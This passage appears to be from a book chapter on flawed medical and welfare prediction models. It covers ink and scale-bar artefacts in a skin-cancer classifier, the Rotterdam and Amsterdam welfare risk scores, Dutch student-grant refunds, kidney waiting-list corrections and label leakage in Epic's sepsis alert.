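Ink therefore turned at least 41 correctly classified moles into false alarms. It also raised the score of the one melanoma the network had missed above the threshold. False alarms at the fixed threshold more than tripled, but the AUROC fell by less than 0.05, so a buyer who looked only at the AUROC would have thought the problem minor. With 107 moles, the drop in specificity is far too large to be due to chance, but 23 melanomas are too few to reveal small changes in sensitivity.

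The cropped pictures gave better results than the unmarked ones, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. It may have helped by removing other distractions near the edge of the picture or by making the mole fill more of the frame, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The researchers also made heat maps showing how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. The maps pointed to the ink as the source of the extra false alarms. They would have been weak evidence on their own, but they agreed with the paired test and showed where in the picture the cue was. The researchers suggested that ink, like the rulers in the Stanford pictures, had been more common in the training pictures of melanomas than in those of benign moles.

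### What the ink costs

The number of extra false alarms in a clinic depends on how many moles the doctors mark before they take the picture. Suppose a clinic scores 1,000 benign moles. If none of them is marked, the network raises about 159 false alarms (15.9%). If 200 are marked, the 800 unmarked moles produce about 127 false alarms and the 200 marked ones about 108:

800 × 15.9% + 200 × 54.2% ≈ 236

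The ink adds 77 false alarms, an increase of almost half. Some of the patients affected will have an unnecessary excision, with a scar and an anxious wait for the laboratory report. The ink is unlikely to make the network miss a melanoma, because it raises the network's scores.

The calculation assumes that doctors mark moles at random, but they mark the ones that worry them. Some of those moles would have set off an alarm without any ink, so the true increase could be smaller. But the score is least useful for these moles, because a doctor who is unsure about a mole circles it, the circle raises the score, and the doctor may then count the same suspicion twice. FotoFinder intends the product for such cases, when a dermatologist wants more information before deciding on a biopsy.

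### Scale bars

Many dermatoscopes put a small ruler in the picture so that doctors can measure the lesion. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested whether these scale bars affect Moleanalyzer pro. They started with pictures of 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas) and digitally added six scale bars from different manufacturers, one per copy. Including the plain pictures, they had 910 images.

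On the plain pictures, the network had a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. None of the six bars changed sensitivity significantly. Two had no significant effect on specificity either, but the other four reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%. The network wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles in the plain pictures, 60 with the mildest of those four bars, and all 107 with the worst.

Only two bars significantly reduced the AUROC, one of them to 0.520, which is close to chance. At least two of the four harmful bars therefore left the ranking of the lesions largely intact while pushing many benign moles over the threshold. A clinic that always used the same dermatoscope could in principle correct for such a bar by raising its threshold. No threshold would have helped much with the worst bar, because the network's scores barely separated moles from melanomas.

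The researchers advised against scale bars in pictures meant for the network unless the software is specifically designed to counteract them. This is harder to follow than advice about ink, because a doctor can photograph a mole before marking it, but a bar that is part of the lens appears in every picture.

Both studies came from the same Heidelberg group. Heidelberg University's library record of the scale bar study does not list the authors' employers, so it does not show whether any of them worked for FotoFinder, the manufacturer. Haenssle and colleagues' paper from the same winter lists one of them, Mohamed Abassi, as a member of the computer science and mathematics faculty at the University of Passau. Holger Haenssle, the last author of the scale bar study, declared in *Digital Dermatology*, a German review of 2026, that FotoFinder and three other makers of skin cancer devices had paid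 him honoraria or travel expenses. Such ties would give a researcher little reason to exaggerate a fault in the product, so they hardly weaken the findings on ink and scale bars. They are a better reason for caution when the same group reports that the product performs well.

### What FotoFinder tells users

In its June 2024 manual for software version 6.1, FotoFinder (2024) instructs doctors not to use the AI Score, its name for the network's output, on hairy skin or within 30 mm of "contaminations or markings". It gives a tattoo as an example and doesn't name surgical ink, but the wording covers ink too. The same list also excludes lesions smaller than 2 mm or larger than 20 mm, skin with psoriasis, eczema or acute sunburn, and patients with skin type IV or higher on the Fitzpatrick scale, from I (the palest) to VI (the darkest).

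FotoFinder explains its rule on skin type by saying that the training pictures showed only types I to III and that nobody had assessed the network on darker skin. It does not explain the rule on markings or mention that ink tends to raise the score. A doctor who knew about this effect and had only a picture with ink in it could distrust a high score and trust a low one somewhat more.

The list does not mention scale bars. Elsewhere in the manual, FotoFinder describes a camera lens with a scaled glass tube, which puts a scale in the picture that doctors can use for analysis and to calibrate the software. FotoFinder also advises doctors to treat the AI Score "with reservations" if they calibrated the picture manually, but does not link this advice to the effect of a visible scale. It is not publicly known whether this scale was one of the six that the Heidelberg group tested, or whether the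 current network still responds to it.

The warning about markings was in the manual by June 2024, almost five years after the ink study, and may have appeared in an earlier edition. A later short guide in Swedish for the updated software, version 6.2 (FotoFinder, 2024), has a 2025 copyright notice and repeats the warning with the same 30 mm limit.

Nothing on record shows that the Heidelberg studies caused FotoFinder to add the warning. The company knew about the scale bar study, because it includes the study in the French version of its list of scientific studies on the product. Its manual refers doctors to the company's list of studies for proof of the network's performance. But tattoos and body hair are obvious sources of error in pictures of skin, so FotoFinder could have excluded them as a routine precaution.

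FotoFinder also offers doctors a heat map. After the software calculates a score, they can click a button to see which areas of the image contributed most, on a scale from red (most important) to blue (least important). According to the manual, this helps to show whether interfering factors in the image affected the result. On its current product page for *Moleanalyzer pro*, the company makes a similar offer and mentions artefacts. The heat map is only available in the online version, so a clinic that runs the network on its own computers gets only the warning.

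A red patch over a pen mark would be a good reason to clean the skin and take another picture. The absence of a red patch is less informative, because a heat map can miss a cue that the model relies on. The map also doesn't show what the score would have been without the ink. The doctor can find that out by taking a second photograph after cleaning the skin, with or without a heat map.

### Whether the network has changed

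FotoFinder has not publicly reported retraining the network to ignore ink, but test results suggest other changes. In the ink study, the network correctly classified 90 of 107 moles and 22 of 23 melanomas in the unmarked pictures. In the scale bar study, it correctly classified 94 moles and 20 melanomas in the plain pictures. Both studies had the same number of each type of lesion, which suggests that the researchers used the same set. If they also used the same photographs, the network or its settings must have changed between the two studies. The later version still responded strongly to scale bars, and the researchers did not publish a new test with ink.

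The only recorded retraining effort concerns sun-damaged skin. *Implementation of artificial intelligence for the detection of cutaneous melanoma*, a 2023 Australian study, found the product less accurate than expected. Experienced researchers consulted for the study speculated that the German company FotoFinder had trained the network on skin without much sun damage. According to the study, the company had since begun adjusting the network and was receiving more pictures of sun-damaged skin.

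Haenssle and colleagues had already seen signs of this problem. The network's specificity was 68.8% on 100 lesions of the face and scalp, mostly from German and other European clinics, but 48.4% on 240 such lesions from Queensland. Many of the benign lesions in the Queensland pictures were next to severely sun-damaged skin, which the researchers suggested might explain the difference. As with ink, something beside the lesion may have raised the score. But sun damage also makes skin cancer more likely, so it is partly legitimate evidence, and a developer could not simply train the network to ignore it. FotoFinder's 2024 manual rules out acute sunburn but not long-term sun damage.

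Researchers who use the product still take precautions against ink. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, a 2025 Heidelberg study, tested the network on ordinary close-up photographs of 350 lesions. The researchers first cropped the photographs to reduce confounders such as skin markings. This suggests that they had no assurance that the problem was gone, but it does not prove that the current network responds to ink, since they may simply have been careful.

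### How the product performs in recent tests

Two recent tests of the product had very different results. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) covered 373 lesions that doctors at two clinics in Queensland had identified as possible melanomas. The doctors photographed and removed each lesion and sent it to a laboratory, which found 114 melanomas. The doctors requested the AI Score only after the consultation, so it could not influence their decisions.

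The network flagged 72 of the 114 melanomas, a sensitivity of 63.2%. It missed the other 42, eight of which had grown into the deeper skin. It also flagged 120 of the 259 other lesions, which gives a specificity of 53.7%. The AUROC was 0.615 at one clinic and 0.602 at the other. Miller and colleagues concluded that the network needed to improve before doctors could use it in Australian clinics. They cite earlier European and American studies of the same product, in which sensitivity ranged from 81.6% to 97.1%.

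A 2026 Heidelberg test is consistent with that higher range. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues report a sensitivity of 91.9%, a specificity of 87.8% and an AUROC of 0.947 on 385 lesions.

Differences between the lesions probably explain much of the gap between the two tests. In Queensland, every benign lesion had looked suspicious enough for an expert to remove it. In Heidelberg, more than half of the lesions were diagnosed through expert assessment and follow-up rather than in a laboratory, so many were probably easier to judge. The melanomas in Heidelberg were also thicker, at 1.6 mm on average, while none in Queensland exceeded 1 mm. Thin melanomas tend to be harder to recognise, and doctors most want to find them. The Queensland test also used software version 3.4, on patients recruited from 2021 to 2024, so its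 results may not apply well to the version that FotoFinder sells today.

Neither test measured the effect of ink, but the Heidelberg test gives a baseline for comparison. Zimmermann and colleagues took 2,744 pictures, photographing each lesion repeatedly while varying the zoom and rotating the camera. The network's classification changed between benign and malignant in 7.5% of the repeat pictures. In the ink study, it changed for at least 38% of the benign moles. Ink therefore had an effect about five times as large as ordinary variation between photographs, though the comparison is rough because the lesions and probably the software version were different. Since the classification can change between repeat pictures anyway, a doctor who retakes one picture without ink and gets a different result cannot be sure that the ink was responsible.

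### A warning compared with a repair

A warning has advantages here. FotoFinder could add a sentence to the manual without changing the network, so it did not need to test a new version or risk making the network worse at recognising melanomas. Ink is also easy to see, unlike many of the cues in chest X-rays, and the doctor usually put it there. Following the warning takes no extra work if the doctor takes the picture before marking the skin.

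The warning's effect depends on how many doctors follow it. Suppose that, without a warning, doctors in the clinic with 1,000 benign moles would mark 200 of them with ink before taking the picture. If the warning prevents half of these markings, the number of false alarms falls from 236 to about 197. If it prevents 90%, the number falls to about 167, close to the 159 that the clinic would have without any ink. A warning that nearly everyone follows therefore reduces false alarms from ink almost as much as repairing the model would. There are no published figures on how many Moleanalyzer pro users follow the warning.

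FotoFinder's list of foreseeable misuse includes a doctor who requests a score for an unsuitable picture, for example one with body hair or a visible tattoo. The company lists misuse as a remaining risk that "cannot be ruled out completely" despite written instructions and training. It also disclaims liability for damage that results from ignoring the manual. This shifts the legal risk to the doctor, along with the work of screening out unsuitable pictures, and leaves the company with less reason to pay for fixing the model.

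The manual is also needlessly hard to follow. The warning is on page 17 of more than 60, and other passages conflict with the list of exclusions it appears in. FotoFinder rules out pictures of the palms and soles, but its list of suitable conditions includes moles and melanomas that occur there. It also rules out hairy skin but lists ringworm of the scalp and beard as suitable. A doctor who read only one of the lists would get the wrong answer.

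Even if every user follows the warning, patients whose moles are on tattooed skin lose whatever benefit the score would have given them. Ink washes off and a doctor can shave off hair, but nobody can remove a tattoo just to photograph a mole. A network that ignored markings could serve these patients too.

FotoFinder could also add a check that detects ink and withholds the score until the doctor takes a new picture. The doctor would not need to remember the manual, and the network that classifies the mole would stay the same. The company would have to test the check, because missing faint marks would give false reassurance and rejecting too many pictures would annoy users. Testing it would still take much less work than validating a new cancer classifier.

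Avoiding new validation also becomes a weaker reason for relying on a warning as time passes. If FotoFinder is retraining the network for sun-damaged skin, it has to test the new version anyway, and it could include pictures with and without ink. The Heidelberg group already has 130 suitable lesions. Running them through the current version would show whether ink still affects its results. If it doesn't, the company could relax the warning. Until someone publishes such a test, doctors should assume that the fault remains.

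The warning was a sensible first response to a fault that users can see and easily avoid. But it is a poor permanent solution because the maker keeps updating the product, and particularly because the manual doesn't mention scale bars, which had an even larger effect than ink in the worst case.

Regulators have commented on the product, but not publicly on the ink. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, notes that version 3.4 was on the European market as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category. The British medicines regulator had reported no safety issues with it but thought it belonged in Class IIa, because a missed diagnosis poses a moderate risk to the patient. The version Zimmermann and colleagues tested was certified in Class IIa. The regulator was concerned about missed cancers, whereas ink mainly causes false alarms.

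FotoFinder would have difficulty finding the patients whose moles were scored with ink beside them before the warning existed. The online version deletes each picture from the company's server as soon as the network has scored it, and pictures scored by the offline version never leave the clinic. Only the clinics could search their archives for marked moles with high scores and check whether the score had led to an excision. It is not publicly known whether any clinic has done so, or how many patients a search would find.

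## Withdrawing a model and correcting its past decisions

Switching a model off makes sense when the harm is serious, no warning or restriction would prevent it, and staff have a workable alternative. A dermatologist who has read FotoFinder's manual can photograph a mole before inking it, but a welfare official who receives a risk score calculated from 315 facts about a person has no comparable precaution, because nobody can tell her how much of the score to ignore.

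The decision to withdraw a faulty model depends partly on the alternative, because the model may still do some good. Suppose a chest X-ray model finds 30 of 50 untreated collapsed lungs a year and is used only to reorder the reading queue. The 30 patients it finds wait 15 minutes for a radiologist instead of 90, and the 20 it misses wait 95 instead of 90. Switching it off would add 2,250 minutes of waiting in total for the first group and remove 100 for the second. A department that also sends patients home when the model finds nothing should stop that use at once, but could still use the model to order the queue. Patients lose little when a hospital turns off a sepsis alert that mostly fires after doctors have begun treatment.

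### A missed-appointment model in San Francisco

In 2020 three doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, Sara Murray, Robert Wachter and Russell Cucina, described a model in their hospital's commercial record system that predicted which patients would miss an appointment. Its inputs included earlier missed visits, as well as ethnicity, religion, financial class and body mass index. These could be identified without a heat map because the inputs were named.

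A clinic can use such scores to double-book, giving a second patient the same slot as someone who may not come. Suppose the model gives one patient a 40% chance of missing the visit, and the clinic adds a second patient who has a 90% chance of coming. The slot now goes unused 4% of the time instead of 40%. But if the first patient does come, there is a 90% chance that the two must share the doctor's time, which means a longer wait or a hurried visit. These delays and rushed visits fall on patients who come despite a high predicted risk of missing the visit. When the prediction rests partly on income or ethnicity, many of them will be people who already have trouble getting care.

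This objection holds even if the scores are accurate. Poorer patients may really miss more visits, because they have no transport or cannot leave work. Deleting the four inputs would not fully answer the objection either, since a record of missed visits carries some of the same information.

UCSF decided against using its no-show predictions to double-book appointments and used them instead to help patients attend. A reminder or a lift to the clinic does no harm to a patient who would have come anyway. It is not publicly known how many patients elsewhere were double-booked because of such predictions.

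### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a model from the consulting firm Accenture to choose which of them to check, and in 2018 it took over the model's development. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, the city ranked all recipients by score and selected about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to send in bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to reduced benefits or large repayments.

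In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, and so bias the model's results. The auditors also found that the people whom the city called in could not see what part the model had played. The city accepted all six of their recommendations. The city's own tests had meanwhile shown that some groups were over-represented among the highest scores. It removed several proxies but could not get rid of the bias, and it stopped using the model that year.

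Rotterdam last used the model in 2021, before journalists published their analysis of it in 2023, but some later accounts reverse this order. The city's executive confirmed the 2021 date in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the city council. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article that MIT Technology Review reported with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, credits the 2023 exposé with forcing the suspension.

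The journalists had asked dozens of cities for similar material, and only Rotterdam shared its code. In autumn 2022 it also agreed to hand over the trained model. It refused to release the training data, but the charts it sent instead accidentally included the data, without names or phone numbers. This let the journalists run paired tests. They made two copies of the dataset, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared each person's two scores. They did the same for other variables.

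Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which Lighthouse Reports produced with the magazine WIRED, shows how personal details change an invented recipient's position in the ranking. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked at 16,815, and everyone above 27,000 was at risk of a check. Changing the recipient's sex to female added 4,542 places. Having two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship added 3,267 and trouble paying bills added 1,959, for a final position of 28,717. Among the real people in the data, those who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to rank as high risk as those who had. Parents were just over twice as likely to rank as high risk as non-parents.

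Several of these patterns had a poor basis. The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, some after anonymous tips and others in sweeps of particular groups. Only 52 of them were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, yet being young raised the score more than anything else. The model also recorded a caseworker's comment only as present or absent, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

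The paired tests showed that the model relied on sex, language and family circumstances, but they could not show that all of these were spurious cues, because the city refused to release figures on which groups had actually broken the rules more often. The legal objection does not depend on those figures, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin even if language predicts violations.

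Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2022), a set of ministerial answers to parliament, also gives Rotterdam's case for the model, which was that the city could not check everyone within a year or two and that the model spared lower-risk recipients the paperwork. An internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means it found three violations for every two in a random sample of the same size, then without the model the city would have to call in 1,500 people a year instead of 1,000, or find fewer violations. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the same evaluation, thought the model was "essentially random guessing", in which case the city lost almost nothing by removing it. The city had used random selection alongside the model all along, so it had an alternative ready.

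The city kept developing a successor until 2023, when its executive told the council in September that the work was on hold. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, set out the conditions under which an independent committee would accept such a model. The committee would allow missed appointments with the city as a criterion, but not sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children or a caseworker's view of someone's assertiveness. It also thought the training method was too complex for a city to explain its choices to the people affected. Like UCSF, the committee considered what a score would lead to, and it would permit more variables if the check were an offer of help with the paperwork.

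The committee also accepted age as a variable. In Rotterdam, age was the most influential variable, but its influence was based on data from only 52 young people. A list of permitted variables therefore does not prevent a model from relying on a cue that the data cannot support.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures when it designed Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The model used 15 variables and left out sex, nationality and age. People could follow its arithmetic, and the city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city first tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

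Lighthouse Reports later obtained the results for each group. For the first version, they were as follows.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

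The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the row. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and on that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. An applicant who had done nothing wrong might care more about the third row, where the gap is 70%. Dutch applicants fare worse in the last row.

According to the labels, about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones had nothing to investigate (the second row divided by the third). When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot give both groups equal results on every measure. The labels came from human judgements that the city admitted were partly subjective, so some of the difference may come from the investigators' judgement.

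People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. To correct this, the city's data scientists reweighted the training data. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among the cases labelled worth investigating, and did the opposite among the remaining cases. This weakened the association between nationality and suspicion, and the two groups became almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. However, the gap in the last row of the table grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

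In March 2022, the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, had asked Amsterdam to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the model was out of proportion to the problem. The city went ahead, stating in its public register of algorithms that it would decide after a pilot whether residents were better off.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model increased the number of investigations, which the city had wanted to reduce, and was barely better than caseworkers at picking the right applications to investigate. It was also now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

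Part of this had a simple explanation. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of applicants, so the alarm threshold was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias was harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had equal numbers of male and female applicants, and the model wrongly flagged 240 people. A 22% gap would mean 132 women and 108 men, and 240 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in ten. If there were fewer wrong flags, chance would be an even more plausible explanation. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%.

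Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, though he accepted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. He later told the council he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

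Amsterdam replaced the model with its old process, in which caseworkers decide whom to investigate. The city's own analysis had shown that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought that going back to them was "a bit like no decision". His complaint is fair as far as bias goes. But the model was meant to reduce the number of investigations and instead increased it, so it had failed regardless of bias, and the caseworkers were at least no worse at finding errors. The remaining fault is that Amsterdam promised a study of bias among its caseworkers and then, the Pulitzer Center reports, postponed it several times.

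The pilot also left the city with few caseworker decisions to compare with the model's. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during those months, although MIT Technology Review says a caseworker reviewed each application in parallel. A parallel review would have shown which people the model flagged but a caseworker would not have flagged. Those are the people to contact first if the model turns out to be faulty.

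### How a look-back works

To help the people a model has already scored, an organisation needs to know, for each person, which version of the model produced the score, what the inputs, score and threshold were that day, what staff did as a result, and how the case ended. The version Rotterdam gave the journalists dated from 2020, so a different version may have scored a person the city selected in 2018.

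With these records, the organisation can repeat the paired test on real cases. It neutralises the cue, recalculates every score and looks for people whose classification changes. If the model ranks people for a fixed number of places, the organisation has to rank the whole list again, because each person's position depends on everyone else's score. If Rotterdam did this for sex, the people who dropped out of the top 1,000 would be those it had checked because of that cue.

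Correcting a diagnostic model's past decisions also requires a search for patients whose illness it missed. They are among the cases it did not flag, which usually far outnumber the flagged ones and which nobody has followed up. A hospital can narrow the search to patients who lacked the cue and whom no doctor examined independently soon afterwards.

If records are missing, or staff added their own bias to the model's, recalculating scores will not identify everyone who was wronged. The organisation can then treat all decisions from the affected period as suspect. This costs more and helps some people who were not wronged, but those who were do not have to prove what a model did to them years ago.

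The remedy depends on the harm. A fine can be refunded with an apology, and a lost place in a queue can be restored. A wrongly reassured patient can be re-examined, though the disease may have progressed by then. Nobody can reverse an unnecessary excision, so the patient can only receive an explanation and perhaps compensation.

### Repaying Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. DUO, the agency that pays it, checked for students who had only pretended to move out. According to the technology news outlet Computable, it used a risk score to choose whom to check, based on type of education, age and the distance between two addresses. Students with a non-European migration background scored higher on these criteria, although none of them was a student's origin. The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria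 and judged their use discriminatory and unlawful. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) adds that vocational students were more likely to be labelled high risk and checked.

Journalists at NOS op 3 and Investico exposed the pattern in June 2023. The education minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had to stop using the risk model at once, and he commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate. He concluded in his response to the investigation that there had been indirect discrimination (Ministerie van OCW, *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs*). PwC had found it likely that DUO checked students in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than even the risk profile would predict. The model therefore accounted for only part of the bias. Members of parliament later cited further research that had found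 bias throughout the checking process (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

In November 2024 the government decided to reverse every financial measure that DUO had taken under the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023. It did not try recalculating the scores without the offending criteria, an approach that would have missed students whom staff had picked out for other reasons. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* puts the cost at €61 million for more than 10,000 students, or about €6,000 each. The previous cabinet had already apologised, according to Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), the minister's letter to parliament that month.

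The ministry decided to repay everyone because DUO had based its decisions on unlawfully obtained information, so even a student who really had lived with her parents gets her fine back. Rotterdam's executive defended its own checks. It argued that a consultant followed the same procedure whether the model or a random draw had selected the recipient, that the checks were not fraud investigations, and that nobody had therefore been wrongly branded a fraudster. In its letter to the council, it mentioned no review of past cases. The two governments disagreed on whether a biased selection invalidates an otherwise accurate finding. If it does, everyone who lost money has a claim. Otherwise, only people with wrong findings are owed anything, and the many who were checked and cleared have no claim with the city or in court.

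In the Dutch case, DUO began revising past decisions in September 2025, more than two years after it stopped using the model. In April 2026 the education ministry (OCW) acknowledged that students might have suffered material or non-material harm beyond the money they had paid. A refund also does not compensate students who went through a home visit but paid no fine.

### Restoring time on the kidney transplant list

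In the United States, the formula doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test, age and sex long included a term for race. *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* describes how the formula gave higher estimates to Black patients than to White patients, which delayed Black patients' referral for a transplant. Any doctor could read the term in the formula, so nobody needed interpretability to discover it. The case is included here for the correction that followed, because patients waiting for a kidney needed the time they had lost restored.

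A widely used version of the kidney function equation multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Adults can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 without the race term would have had 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 with it, and so would not have qualified. Her estimate without the term had to fall to about 17.3 first, which could take months or years, while a White patient with the same test result was already building up waiting time.

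The national transplant network banned race-based formulas from the list in 2022. From January 2023, it required transplant hospitals to search their records for Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula and apply to backdate those patients' waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,000 patients had received credit for additional waiting time.

This look-back was unusually simple. The hospitals had a list of patients, dated blood tests and a formula that they could recalculate by hand, and the network could restore the waiting time that patients had lost. Even so, the correction could not help people who had died waiting or whose doctors had never referred them to a transplant hospital. Patients without old test results might also have been unable to prove an earlier start date. Because there are too few kidneys, moving any patient up the list also pushed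 others back.

Most of these steps would be harder for a clinical AI product with a hidden cue than they were for the grant checks or the kidney formula. For example, an emergency department that had used the collapsed lung model would need the old X-rays, the model's output for each, and a record of which patients had left before a radiologist's report. It could recall those patients for an examination. For the others, the radiologist would normally have caught the mistake within hours.

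## Rebuilding the model: sepsis alerts and care management scores

FotoFinder added a warning without changing its network, and Rotterdam switched its model off. Epic Systems, an American company that makes hospital record software, instead built a new version of its sepsis model while hundreds of hospitals were still using the old one.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. Epic's software holds the records of 54% of American patients, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), so a warning built into it can reach many wards. Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression that scores each patient from 0 to 100 and recalculates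 the score every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff see an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

### Treatment orders as inputs

The inputs to version 1 included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders an antibiotic. The score rises at the next update, and the doctor gets an alert about the patient she has just begun to treat. This is label leakage. Like the "PORTABLE" mark on an X-ray, the cue remains predictive at other hospitals.

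The first large independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre, 2,552 of them with sepsis. It did not look for leakage. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis (67%). It correctly flagged the other 843 patients with sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%.

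All but 183 of those 843 patients were already getting antibiotics on time, so the hospital had to look at 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from its own tests at three sites. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the Michigan study said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on an imprecise definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone. Billing codes show that a patient had sepsis during a stay but not when it began, so a test based on them can count a score that rose after treatment had started as a correct prediction.

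In September 2021 the health news outlet STAT suggested in a headline that the model's variables might explain its failures, but it took longer to show how much they mattered.

### The timing test

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) used the timestamped scores that Epic's model had produced at the Michigan hospital between October 2018 and December 2020. Because the model belonged to Epic, they could not delete the orders from a patient's record and recalculate the score. They represented each of 77,582 hospitalisations, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis, by its highest score, then repeated the calculation with earlier and earlier cut-off times.

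| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The second row, unlike the first, excludes every score from after the patient already had sepsis, when the record contains abnormal test results and the treatment itself. Excluding those scores also removes an advantage that came from longer stays and was unrelated to prediction. The median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 for the others, so over a whole stay, patients with sepsis had about three times as many scores and more chances of a high one.

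The last row excludes the time between the doctor's first response and when the patient met the criteria. The researchers identified a response by orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

Suppose a patient scores 2, 3 and 4 during the morning. At noon a doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics, and at 12:20 the score is 9. The patient meets the criteria at 1:00 and scores 20 that evening. With a threshold of 6, the first two methods count this patient as caught. The last method counts the patient as missed, because the highest score before noon was 4.

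The positive predictive value in the last row deserves more attention than the AUROC. About 5% of the alerts that came before treatment were true, and sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all hospitalisations, so a patient flagged at that stage was about as likely to have sepsis as one picked at random. The AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because cutting a record short leaves fewer scores to take the highest from.

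Leakage does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because an early cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The median sepsis patient had 79 orders on record on meeting the criteria and 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. The difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of what the orders contributed, and it may be too low, since nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's worry about a patient.

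A hospital deciding whether to keep the alerts can ignore this distinction, because either way the alerts did not help before treatment. It mattered a good deal to Epic. If leakage explains less than half of the fall, removing the orders from the model's inputs would make its measured performance less inflated without making it much better at spotting sepsis early.

The researchers also applied the cut-off to each kind of order separately. The AUROC was 0.61 before fluids and 0.53 before blood cultures. It was 0.55 before the first treatment (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 before the first diagnostic test (lactate or blood culture). Doctors' suspicion probably entered the record through several kinds of order, so removing antibiotics alone might not have been enough. But tests tend to come before treatment, so part of this difference may again be due to there being less data in the record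 by then.

The study covered a single hospital and used orders as a stand-in for what doctors were thinking. But the method requires only stored scores and the times of orders, so a hospital can run it on a product whose workings are secret, whether or not the law treats that product as a medical device.

### Hospitals that paused the alerts

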